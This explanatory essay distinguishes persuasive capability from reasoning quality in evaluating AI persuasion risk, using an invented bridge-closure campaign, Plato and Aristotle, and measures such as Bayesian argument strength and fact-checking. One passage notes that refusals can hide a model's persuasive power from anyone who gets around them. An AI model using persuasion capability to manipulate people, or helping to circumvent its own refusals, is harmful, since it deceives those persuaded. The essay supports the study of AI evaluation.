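# Separating persuasive capability from reasoning quality in evaluating AI persuasion risk

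## What is the difference between persuading well and reasoning well?

Persuasion is an attempt to change what another person believes, wants or does through communication that leaves them free to resist. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a persuasive message in seconds or argue with one person at length. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of AI risks by an international group of experts, warns that malicious actors can use such systems to manipulate people into harmful decisions. Companies and researchers therefore test how well AI models persuade. A high score on such a test shows that people changed their minds, but not whether they had good reason to. Most of the difficulty in judging the risk comes from confusing the two.

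In an invented case, a town is about to vote on closing its old road bridge to traffic. An engineer inspected the bridge and found that rust had eaten away a third of the thickness of two of its six main girders, so it can no longer safely carry the buses that cross it every day. The engineer also priced a repair that would keep the bridge safe for another ten years, at £600,000. If the bridge closes, ambulances will take eight minutes longer to reach the east bank.

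The campaign to close the bridge drafts four messages. The first is a well-reasoned, polished letter that opens with the morning school bus. The campaigners give the engineer's figures and admit the ambulance delay and the possible repair. They reply that the town can station an ambulance on the east bank, and that the repair would use up most of the money set aside for a new crossing. The second is a well-reasoned, plain memo, with the same facts and answers in a numbered list under the heading "Girder section loss". The third is a polished but badly reasoned flyer. Under a photograph of a collapsed bridge in another county, the campaigners write in short, memorable sentences that this bridge is 110 years old, that the other was 108, and that no parent should have to wonder. The fourth is a badly reasoned, plain note, in which they write that the town should close the bridge because it is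 old and another old bridge fell down.

The letter and the memo have the same *reasoning quality*, which is how well an argument supports its conclusion. They differ in *persuasive style*, which covers features of delivery, such as fluency, confidence, warmth, length and order, that can change while the reasons stay the same. *Persuasive capability* is how large a change the campaigners can produce in their readers when they try. It is a property of the campaigners rather than of any one message, so a campaign office could have a great deal of it and still print only flyers.

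Reasons and style sometimes overlap. If the campaigners change "the girders may fail under a bus" to "the girders will fail under a bus" to make the memo sound more confident, they change the claim as well as the tone, and may turn a true claim into a false one. Mentioning a school bus in the letter catches the reader's attention, but it also provides evidence, because buses overload the girders.

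Reasoning quality is a property of the message, so it has to be judged separately from how many people the message persuades. The flyer could win more votes than the memo and still be the worse argument. O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, argues generally for keeping descriptions of a message apart from its effects. If one message is longer than another, it is still longer when readers fail to notice the difference. On O'Keefe's view, argument quality should work the same way. If researchers define a good argument as one that readers respond to favourably, then a study of whether good arguments persuade only tests whether messages with one effect on readers also have another, and it can't show what makes an argument good.

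### Three parts of reasoning quality

An argument can be flawed because its claims are inaccurate, because they don't adequately support the conclusion, or because the persuader leaves out relevant information. A message may have one of these flaws without the others.

Suppose the campaigners falsely write that all six girders have rusted through. If the claim were true, it would be an excellent reason to close the bridge, so the conclusion follows well enough from the claim, and the only fault is that the claim is false.

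The flyer has the opposite fault. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct in it, but its facts give little support to its conclusion. The bridge is 110 years old, though age adds very little evidence once an engineer has measured the girders. The bridge in the photograph did collapse, but it stood on timber piles and fell in a flood. Support also comes in degrees. A single rusted bolt is some evidence that the bridge is unsafe, but not nearly enough to justify closing a road.

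If we cut the paragraph about the repair from the memo, every remaining sentence is still true and relevant to safety. But readers will think the town must choose between closure and danger, when the engineer had described a third option. Misleading people with true statements is called *paltering*, and it is hard to catch because readers would need to know what was left out.

Scholars of argument make a similar distinction. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) sets out a taxonomy in which premises should be rationally worthy of belief, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it, and the argument as a whole should rebut the counterarguments one can anticipate. The taxonomy lists success in persuading the target audience separately, as "rhetorical effectiveness". Logicians have a narrower standard, *soundness*, which requires true premises and a conclusion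 that follows from them. Even the campaign's letter, as written, is not sound, because rusted girders make closure sensible but do not strictly entail it.

Good reasoning also doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. The campaigners argue badly in the flyer for what may well be the correct decision, and they could be arguing carefully in the memo for the wrong one if evidence that nobody has yet collected points the other way.

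### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

To measure how the letter changes readers' opinions, a researcher might recruit 1,000 residents and ask each of them how much they agree, from 0 to 100, that the town should close the bridge. The researcher then randomly assigns half of them to read the letter and the other half, the control group, to read something unrelated, such as a notice about library hours. Then everyone answers the same question again.

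Say that average agreement among the letter's readers goes from 42 to 53, and in the control group from 42 to 45. The *persuasive effect* is the difference between the two groups afterwards:

53 − 45 = 8 percentage points.

The ratings of the letter's readers rose by 11 points, but 3 of those points would have come anyway, perhaps because the first question set people thinking or because a lorry hit the parapet that week, so the letter's effect was 8 points. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect of conversations with chatbots in the same way. The comparison does not need the first rating, since a random draw makes the two groups alike on average. Researchers collect it because people start from very different positions, and accounting for those differences makes the estimate more precise. It also lets them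 look separately at the people who began as opponents.

Eight points is an average, so every reader may have moved by 8 points, or one in ten may have moved by 80 while the rest didn't move.

The figure also depends on what the control group does. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots influence people's views on policy proposals, the control participants also chat with a bot, but about travel. This matters because half of the test's topics concern dealings between people and chatbots, and merely talking to a chatbot might change a person's opinion of chatbots. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, instead give their control group information cards that already favour one side. Their comparison measures what a chatbot adds beyond the effect of slanted reading material, so the chatbot could have changed people's minds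 even if the two groups' views shifted equally.

Asking people how convincing they found a message is different from measuring how much it changed their opinion. A reader can admire a message without changing their mind, or change their mind without noticing. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, uses both measurements. Participants rate their opinion on whether feminism has gone too far, from 0 to 10, before and after the conversation. Those who talked to the AI also rate how persuasive they found it, also from 0 to 10. The control group had no conversation to rate, so there is no baseline to subtract from the persuasiveness ratings.

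Ratings of convincingness can look reliable and still rank two messages in the wrong order. In a hypothetical test, eight residents start with the same opinion of the bridge, then four read the letter and four read the memo.

| | Convincingness ratings | Average | Support for closure afterwards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 65 | 46, 56, 66, 76 | 61 |
| Memo | 46, 56, 66, 76 | 61 | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 65 |

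Readers rated the letter more convincing, but the memo produced more support for closure, so a campaign that chose by ratings would print the less persuasive message. A researcher could miss this by looking only at differences among readers of the same message, where those who found it more convincing ended up more in favour of closure. Researchers disagree about how well ratings can substitute for measures of actual persuasiveness, and *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites work on both sides.

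Persuasion can also affect behaviour, which may not track changes in opinion. A resident who moves from 20 to 40 on the agreement scale has changed their mind a good deal but will probably still vote against closure. Another, already at 90, has almost no room to move on the scale but may sign a petition that nobody had shown them before. Akbulut and colleagues therefore record whether people will sign a petition or give up part of their payment, as well as what they believe. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) likewise treats support for a petition and signing it as two outcomes. The two kinds of result are easily confused because both are reported in percentage points, but 8 percentage points means a shift in the average rating on the agreement scale and eight more signers in every hundred people for signatures.

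### Why a single score is ambiguous

Suppose the campaign hands its writing to an AI model. In the same test, last year's version moved residents by 5 points on average and this year's moves them by 8. These scores alone don't show whether the new version is more dangerous. It may give better reasons, by finding the inspection report and addressing the worry about ambulances. It may mislead better, by leaving out the repair or inventing a second inspection. Or it may refuse less often.

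Most writers on the subject distinguish *rational persuasion* from *manipulation*, which roughly matches the difference between better reasons and better deception. Rational persuasion openly offers reasons and evidence that the other person can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses or exploits that person's reasoning, for example by deception or pressure. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, suggest that there may be no clear line when facts are used selectively, as in the memo without its repair paragraph. Bad reasoning is also not always manipulation. A resident who sincerely believes the flyer and shows it to a neighbour is passing on a poor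 argument in good faith. How much of this is morally wrong is disputed, as is whether rational persuasion is always harmless.

Refusals lower a model's average score. Suppose that both versions of the model move people by 10 points whenever they argue for closure, and that a refusal moves nobody. If last year's version refused half of the requests, its average was 0.5 × 10 = 5. If this year's refuses a fifth, its average is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The score rose because the model's *willingness* to attempt persuasion increased, while its *ability*, meaning how large an effect it produces when it tries, stayed the same.

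Researchers define persuasion differently. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Must Read*, a survey of research on persuasion by computers, start from a definition that includes only successful efforts. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, count any attempt, because they want to know what a model will agree to do. Designers of tests that score success must also decide how to treat refusals. Scoring them as zero measures how persuasive the model is as deployed, while excluding them measures how persuasive it is when it is willing to do the task (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026, *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*). Some refusals are also hard to recognise. For example, a model told to write that all six girders have rusted through may write instead that only two have rusted, and only partly. This can be scored as a weak attempt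 at persuasion even though the model has corrected a falsehood.

A steady score can be as misleading as a rising one. A third version of the campaign's model might move people by 20 points when it argues but refuse three requests in four. Its average would be 0.25 × 20 = 5 points, the same as last year's version, but anyone who got around the refusals would have a persuader twice as strong.

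## Did Plato and Aristotle think persuasion could be separated from sound argument?

Athenians of the fourth century BC decided lawsuits and public policy by voting after speeches, and teachers of public speaking sold lessons in how to win. Plato and his pupil Aristotle both accepted that a speaker could win with a bad argument, but they differed on what such a speaker has to know and how the skill relates to honest reasoning.

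### The orator and the doctor

In Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, Socrates asks Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of rhetoric, what he teaches. Gorgias answers that it is the power to persuade juries, councils and assemblies. Socrates objects that a teacher of arithmetic also persuades people, so persuasion alone doesn't set rhetoric apart. They agree that belief differs from knowledge, because only beliefs can be false, and that persuasion can produce either knowledge, as teaching does, or conviction alone. They also agree that rhetoric in the courts produces only conviction, because no speaker could teach so many people about such important matters in so short a time.

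The conviction may still be true. Gorgias boasts that he has often persuaded patients to accept medicine or surgery when his brother, a doctor, could not. If the doctor prescribed correctly, the patient ends up with a true belief but no understanding of it. Gorgias relied on the doctor to know which treatment to recommend.

Gorgias also claims, more boldly, that if an orator and a doctor competed before any city's assembly for the post of physician, the orator would win. Socrates gets him to concede that the orator would be more convincing than the doctor only to a crowd, meaning people who don't know medicine. So the orator doesn't need to learn about health, only to master a technique for seeming, to the ignorant, to know more than the experts.

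Once Gorgias grants that condition, the gap between persuading and knowing depends on the audience. Suppose the orator wins 70% of votes from townspeople and 10% from physicians, and the two audiences differ only in their medical knowledge. Neither figure measures the orator's persuasiveness in general. A researcher would conclude that a speaker's medical knowledge matters little after testing only townspeople, but that it is nearly all that matters after testing only physicians.

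The claim would be false if ignorant audiences reliably sided with the doctor, and Socrates comes close to saying that they do. He points out that when a city appoints doctors or shipbuilders, it chooses the most skilful and doesn't ask orators for advice. People who know no medicine can apparently still tell who does. Gorgias replies that Athens built its harbours and walls on the advice of Themistocles and Pericles, who were politicians.

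Orators might also beat experts in the experts' own fields. In *On Sophistical Refutations*, his study of fallacies, Aristotle says that specialists generally lose to non-specialists who use a certain kind of trick. An example is the argument that Coriscus is different from Socrates, Socrates is a man, and therefore Coriscus is different from a man. The specialists lose because they have no practice in drawing the distinction needed to answer it. But people can lose an exchange without changing their minds, so a doctor who loses to an orator may go on prescribing as before.

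### What a deceiver has to know

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, the title character repeats the common view that an orator need only know what will seem just to the crowd, because persuasion comes from what seems true. Socrates asks him to suppose that neither of them knows what a horse is, but that Socrates knows Phaedrus takes it to be the tame animal with the longest ears. Socrates could then praise the donkey as a mount for battle and talk Phaedrus into buying one. In the same way, an orator who can't tell good from evil may talk a city into something much worse.

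The donkey example shows that ignorant persuaders are dangerous, but not that they are less persuasive. Socrates argues for that separately, using the case of a liar. Listeners are more easily misled between things that differ only slightly, so a deceiver should lead them away from the truth in small steps, each closely resembling the last. But nobody can judge how closely something resembles the truth without knowing the truth, so even a skilled liar has to know it.

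Plato says that a speaker who knows the subject must also study the soul, learn which kinds of speech move which kinds of person, recognise those kinds of person in practice, and know when to keep silent. Socrates and Phaedrus agree that rhetoric has more power when people disagree about what a word means, as with "justice", than when everyone means the same thing by it, as with "iron".

On this account, persuasive skill depends on what the speaker knows, but the speech itself can be as misleading as the speaker wants. For example, the engineer who inspected a bridge would be best able to lie about its condition, because she would know how far she could exaggerate the rust before a colleague noticed.

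The weak step in Plato's argument is the one about resemblance. To sell the donkey, Socrates needed to know only what Phaedrus thought a horse was, not anything about horses themselves. Plato could reply that the trick fails once the buyer talks to someone who knows horses. In that case the theory predicts that ignorant persuaders will do worse than informed ones, especially with listeners who ask questions, and steady success by ignorant speakers would count against it. But Socrates also says that a speaker who pursues opinions without knowing the truth has an art that is "ridiculous, and not an art at all". If he can say this of every ignorant speaker who succeeds, no evidence could count against his claim, because it would only describe how he uses the word "art".

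### Aristotle's two arts

Plato often used the word *dialectic* for the philosopher's method of finding the truth. Aristotle used it for something more modest. His *Topics* is a guide to a kind of debate in which one person defends a thesis and another asks questions, trying to derive from the answers a conclusion that contradicts it. For example, the answerer might hold that the town should close every old bridge. Under questioning, the answerer agrees that the town should not close a safe bridge and that some old bridges are safe, which together contradict the thesis. The questioner has shown that the three opinions can't all be true, but not which of them is false.

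Dialectical arguments start from opinions accepted by everyone, by most people or by the wise, whereas scientific demonstration starts from premises that are true and basic. Aristotle calls reasoning "contentious" if it starts from opinions that only seem to be accepted, or if it only seems to reach its conclusion.

Aristotle's *Rhetoric* opens by calling rhetoric the "counterpart" of dialectic. Practitioners of both can take up any subject, argue either side, and build on what people already accept, but the orator speaks at length to a crowd that is about to decide something. Aristotle defines rhetoric as the ability to see the available means of persuasion in each case, and he doesn't require the orator to succeed. A doctor can give excellent treatment to a patient who will never recover. Similarly, an orator facing a bribed jury might find every available argument, persuade nobody, and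 still be a master of the art, although a researcher measuring persuasive effect would record a zero.

Speakers can persuade by presenting their own character as trustworthy, by stirring their listeners' emotions, or by offering an argument. Aristotle thinks that character may be the most powerful of the three, and that it counts most where certainty is impossible. His view of emotion is less clear. He complains that moving a judge to anger or pity is like warping a carpenter's rule before using it, but later he explains at length how to stir such feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002) sets out several ways of reconciling the two passages. In one, Aristotle objects to ready-made appeals that draw listeners away from the case, but allows feelings that arise from the case itself. On that reading, the bridge campaigners could open their letter with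 the school bus, since buses overload the girders, but they would have to drop the photograph of the other bridge.

The main form of argument in rhetoric is the *enthymeme*, a short deduction from things the audience already accepts, often with a step left out. Aristotle says that to show Dorieus won a contest whose prize is a crown, it is enough to say that he won at the Olympic games. Everyone knows that Olympic victors receive a crown, so listeners add that premise themselves. The campaign's plain note, which says the town should close the bridge because it is old, works the same way. Its readers add the premise that old bridges are unsafe, which is false as a general rule.

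### Is the truth easier to argue for?

Aristotle claims in the first chapter of the *Rhetoric* that true and better positions are by nature "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in". He grants that a trained speaker can argue either side, but he thinks the facts don't support both sides equally. He concludes that when a court decides wrongly, the speakers who had the truth on their side are to blame.

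A true conclusion could be easier to prove without being easier to believe, because an audience might prefer bad arguments even when there are plenty of good ones. It is easier to prove when good arguments are available, as when the campaigners can cite the engineer's measurements because the girders really have rusted. Whether it is easier to believe depends on the listeners, who according to Aristotle have a natural instinct for what is true.

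We could test Aristotle's claim that people find the truth easier to believe by taking questions with known answers, randomly assigning equally skilled speakers to the true and false sides, and counting how many minds each side changes. If the false side did just as well, Aristotle would be wrong. The speakers have to be equally skilled, because otherwise he could attribute the true side's losses to weaker speakers. Researchers now make comparisons of this kind with AI persuaders.

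Some of Aristotle's own observations weaken the claim. He admits that with certain audiences, even the most exact knowledge won't help a speaker convince them. He says jurors deciding other people's affairs listen for their own satisfaction and give in to the speakers instead of judging between them. In the third book, he writes that only proof of the facts should matter, but that other things affect the result considerably, "owing to the defects of our hearers". He adds that nobody uses fine language when teaching geometry. These observations are compatible with truth having a natural advantage if that advantage is one influence among several, but then an opposing speaker with a good voice might be enough to cancel it.

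### One skill, two purposes

Aristotle also says that what makes someone a sophist, a person who deals in sham arguments, is "not his faculty, but his moral purpose". He thinks rhetoric covers both real and merely apparent means of persuasion, and that honest speakers need to know both to answer an opponent who argues unfairly. He concedes that rhetoric can do great harm, but adds that so can strength, wealth, generalship and every other good thing except virtue. Plato has Gorgias defend rhetoric in much the same way, by arguing that if a boxer hits his own father, nobody should blame the trainer.

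If Aristotle is right, a test of ability won't identify sophists, because an honest speaker could score just as high. It would count against him if people who are good at constructing fallacies were regularly poor at constructing sound arguments. He doesn't always keep to the claim himself. In his study of fallacies, he describes the sophist as someone who makes money from seeming wise without being wise, so the sophist differs from the philosopher in knowledge as well as purpose.

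Scholars disagree about how neutral Aristotle took rhetoric to be. Dow (2014), in *Proof-Reading Aristotle's Rhetoric*, argues that Aristotle meant a skill in giving listeners "proper grounds for conviction", so winning over a jury with irrelevant material doesn't count as rhetoric. He argues this partly from Aristotle's contrast between real and apparent means of persuasion, which would make no sense if "persuasive" meant only "effective", since anything that worked would be really persuasive. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry takes rhetoric to be neutral between true and false positions, but agrees that Aristotle wants speakers to argue about the matter at hand.

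On Dow's reading, persuasive skill inherently includes a standard of reasoning, though a fairly weak one. The premises must be acceptable to the audience and give good reason for the conclusion, but they don't have to be true. A speaker could fully meet this standard and still lead a jury to convict an innocent man.

### Arguments that only seem to prove

In *On Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle writes that some arguments resemble proofs the way tin resembles silver, and that inexperienced people see them as if from a distance. He sorts these arguments into thirteen kinds, six that depend on language and seven that don't. In one of his examples, a speaker in court argues that a man is an adulterer because he dresses smartly and wanders about at night. Adulterers may well do both, but so do many other people. The speaker infers "if he wanders at night, he is an adulterer" from "if he is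 an adulterer, he wanders at night", and that inference is invalid even if the man is guilty.

In the last book of the *Topics*, Aristotle separates criticism of an argument from criticism of the person making it. A questioner with an obstructive opponent may produce a bad argument and still have done as well as anyone could. He lists five faults that an argument can have in itself, including that no conclusion follows, that the reasoning is irrelevant to the original thesis, and that the premises are less credible than the conclusion. Failure to make the opponent give in is not one of the five. *Begging the Question as a Criticism of an Argument in Itself* (2016) interprets the faults as successive filters that a critic applies to an argument until its defect shows.

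This separation would be of little use if competent judges couldn't agree on which arguments were fallacies, and the adulterer example shows how they might disagree. The argument fails as a proof, but it is weak evidence if adulterers go out at night more than other men do, and Aristotle counts fallible signs of this sort among the orator's proper materials. Judges would have to agree on how much the speaker was claiming before they could decide whether the argument was a fallacy.

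A dialectical argument also depends on its audience for its premises, because it has to start from accepted opinions, and Persians may reject what Athenians accept. Whether the conclusion follows from those premises does not depend on the audience.

Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca offered one way around this in *The New Rhetoric* (1958). They distinguished persuading a particular audience from convincing a *universal audience* made up of all reasonable people. This standard doesn't depend on who is listening, but nobody can survey the universal audience, so speakers have to imagine it. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca accepted that each culture imagines it differently.

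Frans van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser started instead from the idea that arguers want both to win and to be reasonable. They called the attempt to do both "strategic manoeuvring", which includes choosing which points to raise, adapting them to the audience and finding the right words. It goes wrong when someone breaks the rules of reasonable discussion in order to win, such as the rule against preventing the other side from raising doubts. The campaigners may put the school bus first and leave the girder measurements for the second page, but shouting the engineer down when someone at the public meeting asks about the repair would break that rule.

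## How can an argument be scored without asking whom it convinces?

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have looked for ways to judge an argument without measuring how many people it convinces. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, argues that the number of people convinced is not an adequate measure of quality, because some arguments fool people.

One way to check a proposed standard is to imagine the same argument presented to a different audience. If the score changes, it depends partly on the audience.

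### Validity and soundness

A logician tests an argument for validity by writing out its premises and conclusion and looking for a possible situation in which the premises are all true and the conclusion is false. If there is no such situation, the argument is valid. To show that it is also sound, someone has to establish that the premises are true, which takes an engineer if the argument is about a bridge.

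The campaign's plain note is invalid, since an old bridge may be safe. If the logician adds the premise that the town should close every old bridge, the argument becomes valid but is still unsound. Adding a premise can make any invalid argument valid. Here it moves the fault into the premise, where a critic can see it, but doesn't improve the note.

Validity does not depend on the audience, but it is too strict a standard for most everyday arguments. Hahn gives the example of arguing that a drug is safe because clinical trials have found no side effects. The drug could still be harmful, so the argument is invalid whether it rests on fifty careful trials or one sloppy one. A useful standard would distinguish between these two cases.

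A valid argument can be useless. "The bridge is unsafe, therefore the bridge is unsafe" is valid, and sound if the bridge is unsafe, but it gives a doubter no reason to believe the conclusion. Soundness doesn't rule out paltering either. The campaigners could argue soundly that the bridge can't safely carry buses in its present state and leave out the repair, and a logician who checks only the stated argument would find no fault.

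### Rules of dialogue

In conversation, the other person can ask about whatever the speaker left out. In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe set out rules for *persuasion dialogues*, in which people who disagree each try to win the other over. The rules resemble those of a board game, with a running record of each player's commitments. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) compares their system with several others and describes what they have in common.

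Players can make a claim, challenge one by asking why, give reasons, concede a point or retract one. Each player has a record of *commitments*, which are the positions that player has taken publicly. Claims, reasons and concessions add to the player's own record, retractions remove something from it, and challenges leave it unchanged. In this invented exchange, a campaigner and a resident argue about the bridge.

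| | Move | Campaigner's record | Resident's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The campaigner claims that the town should close the bridge. | Close it | Empty |
| 2 | The resident asks why. | Close it | Empty |
| 3 | The campaigner gives a reason: two main girders are badly rusted. | Close it; girders rusted | Empty |
| 4 | The resident concedes that the girders are rusted. | Close it; girders rusted | Girders rusted |
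| 5 | The resident claims that the town should keep the bridge open, since a repair would make it safe for ten years. | Close it; girders rusted | Girders rusted; keep it open; repair would work |
| 6 | The campaigner retracts the claim that the town should close the bridge. | Girders rusted | Girders rusted; keep it open; repair would work |

The resident wins, because the campaigner has given up the main claim. If the resident had conceded it instead, the campaigner would have won.

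These rules help to expose weak reasoning. In Walton and Krabbe's system, anyone who gives a reason also commits to the link between the reason and the conclusion. Whoever wrote the plain note would have to accept "if the bridge is old, the town should close it", and the opponent would have to concede or challenge that link in the next turn. The rules also stop players from ignoring what follows from their own commitments. A resident who had conceded both that the girders are rusted and that rusted girders mean closure would have to accept closure or withdraw one concession.

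The result still depends on the players. In line 6, the campaigner could have used the reply in the campaign's letter, that the repair would use up most of the money for a new crossing. A better-prepared campaigner might have won with the same opening argument, and a more stubborn one might never have retracted anything. Players' commitments also needn't match their beliefs. Prakken gives the example of a defendant who maintains his innocence in court while knowing that he is guilty. The resident might likewise concede just to go home, and then vote to keep the bridge open.

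Players can also avoid losing by asking "why?" indefinitely. The resident could ask how the campaigner knows about the rust, then why anyone should trust the engineer, and then the engineer's gauge. Prakken mentions two remedies. The players can agree at the start on facts that neither may dispute, or a third party can require the challenger to justify the doubt. In some systems a third party also decides who wins, as a judge does in court. This makes stubbornness matter less, but it lets a player win by persuading the judge.

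Prakken's own system shows who is ahead before anyone gives in. A move stands if the opponent has conceded it or if no attack on it stands. Otherwise it falls. After line 5, nobody has answered the argument about the repair, so it stands and the argument about the girders falls. The resident's "why?" then has no successful answer, and the campaigner is losing. If the campaigner brought up the money for the new crossing, the repair argument would fall and the campaigner would be ahead again. An onlooker can work out who is ahead without knowing what either player believes, but the result depends on which replies the players thought of and what they conceded. This dependence matters when researchers apply such rules to AI. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) do so in debates where each model judges for itself whether it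 has lost.

Hahn's more basic objection is that rules of discussion can't explain why an argument is weak. Some theorists say that "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a fallacy because the speaker unfairly shifts the burden of proof. Hahn replies that the argument looks just as weak outside any discussion. The argument about the drug has the same form but can be good. To tell them apart, we need to know how strong the evidence is.

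### Bayesian argument strength

Probability gives one way to weigh evidence. In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) present a theory in which an argument's strength depends on its content as well as its form. The theory is *Bayesian*, meaning it treats beliefs as probabilities and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how much evidence should change them. They also tested whether the factors in the theory affect people's judgements of three traditional fallacies: arguments from ignorance, circular arguments and slippery slopes.

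The main quantity is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a trial of a harmful drug reveals the harm half the time, and a trial of a safe drug never shows any harm. A single trial that shows no harm has a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 in favour of safety. Ten such trials have a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.5¹⁰ = 1,024. If nobody has run a trial, the absence of reported harm is equally probable whether or not the drug is safe, so the ratio is 1 and an argument for safety based on that absence is worthless.

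In another invented case, a salesman tells a councillor that a new coating stops rust, and cites a favourable study. The councillor had thought there was a 30% chance that the coating works. A study would be favourable with probability 0.6 if it works and 0.2 if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. To find out what she should now believe, we convert her starting probability into odds, multiply by the ratio and convert back:

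0.30 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.43

0.43 × 3 ≈ 1.29

1.29 ÷ (1 + 1.29) ≈ 0.56.

Her belief should rise to about 56%. If it rises to 75%, her odds have gone from 0.43 to 3, so she has treated the ratio as 7. If she would otherwise have stayed at 30%, the salesman's persuasive effect on her is 45 percentage points. The study justifies about 26 of them, and the other 19 came from something else, such as the salesman's confidence or a mistake about how reliable such studies are.

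Walton and others object that people can rarely put exact numbers on these probabilities. Hahn and Oaksford (2006) reply in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* that the numbers can be as rough as the situation allows, and that we can check how much the roughness matters. For example, if we know only that the probability of a favourable study for a useless coating is between 0.1 and 0.3, the ratio lies between 2 and 6, and the councillor should end up between 46% and 72%. Her 75% is still too high, but we could no longer say that 65% was a mistake.

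The same study should also move different people by different amounts.

| Belief before | Warranted belief after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 9 |
| 30% | 56% | 26 |
| 80% | 92% | 12 |

The likelihood ratio is 3 in every row, so people who disagree about the coating can still agree about the strength of the evidence. A persuasive effect in percentage points doesn't measure that strength by itself, because the same evidence could warrant a shift of 9 points among sceptics and 26 points among undecided people. Anyone who starts at 0% or 100% shouldn't change their view at all, however good the evidence.

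Suppose the salesman searched ten independent studies and tells the councillor only that at least one was favourable. If the coating works, the probability of this is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.9999. If it doesn't, the probability is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.12, so her belief should rise from 30% to about 32%.

The statement that a favourable study exists is true in both cases, but it justifies a rise of 26 points in one and only 2 in the other. A councillor who doesn't know about the search will go to 56%. Her arithmetic is correct, but she is using the probabilities for a study that nobody picked for its result. The salesman is paltering, a tactic researchers also study in experiments. If he had reported all ten results, four favourable studies would have left her at about 35%, and three would have brought her down to about 8%.

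If she thinks it equally likely that the salesman searched ten studies or looked at only one, her estimate should be about 39%. So it is reasonable for her to consider who is speaking. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes a growing body of work that treats facts about the source as evidence, although textbooks have traditionally called this a fallacy because they hold that an argument should be judged only on its content. The same sentence would have a ratio of 3 from an inspector who mentions the only study she looked up, and 1.12 from the salesman. The value of an argument therefore depends on how the speaker found the evidence, but still not on whether anyone is convinced.

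Hahn gives two reasons for accepting Bayesian probability as a standard. People whose degrees of belief violate the rules of probability can be led to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose them money overall. People who follow Bayes' rule can also expect to minimize the squared distance between their forecasts and the truth, a common measure of accuracy.

But the calculation can't show whether the study exists. If the salesman made it up, the councillor could follow every step correctly and still end up with an unjustified belief. Logic has the same limit, and Hahn accepts it because she thinks it unrealistic to expect a measure of argument quality to establish whether the premises are true.

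### Fact-checking claim by claim

Fact-checkers can score a message's accuracy without considering how many readers believed it. They split the message into separate statements, set aside any that nobody can check, compare the rest with the best available evidence, and report the share that are true. If they see each statement on its own, the rest of the message is also less likely to sway them.

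The campaign's flyer would get a perfect score for *claim-level truth*, because each of its statements is true. The fact-checkers haven't tested its *conclusion-level truth*, which is whether the conclusion those statements support is true. The salesman would get a perfect score too, since he said only that a favourable study exists.

The share of true statements can also be misleading. If a campaigner makes ten claims and two are false, the score is 80%. The campaigner can raise it to 90% by adding ten true sentences about the town's history, without correcting either false claim. Checkers could count false claims instead, but that would penalize speakers for making more claims. At 90% accuracy, a speaker who makes fifty claims would have five errors, while one who makes ten would have one.

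The score also depends on how the checkers split up the text. "The engineer inspected the bridge and found that two girders had lost a third of their thickness" could be one claim or three: that the engineer inspected the bridge, that two girders were rusted, and that they had lost a third of their thickness. If only the number of girders is wrong, the sentence scores 0% as one claim and 67% as three. An error about the girders also counts for no more than an error about the date of the inspection, although the girders matter much more to the vote.

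Checkers who had the engineer's report could also look for omissions by asking whether the missing repair would have changed what a reader ought to believe. They would then be judging how well the claims support the conclusion, and would need something like a likelihood ratio as well as a list of true and false statements.

### Trained raters

A further option is to ask people to judge the whole argument. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, combined earlier theories into a set of qualities that raters can score. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* describes it as the most commonly adopted scheme. It has three main dimensions:

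- *Cogency* is how acceptable and relevant the premises are, and whether they are sufficient for the conclusion.
- *Effectiveness* is how well the argument persuades its target audience, through qualities such as clarity, emotional appeal and the speaker's credibility.
- *Reasonableness* is how much the argument helps to resolve the disagreement, including how well it answers the objections one could anticipate.

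Raters can notice faults that a fact-checker would miss. For example, they could score the flyer low for cogency because its true statements give so little information about this particular bridge. But raters often score the same argument differently. In the original study, three experts scored 320 online debate posts on 15 dimensions, each from 1 to 3. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) reports their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Agreement ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, even though all three experts had co-written the original study.

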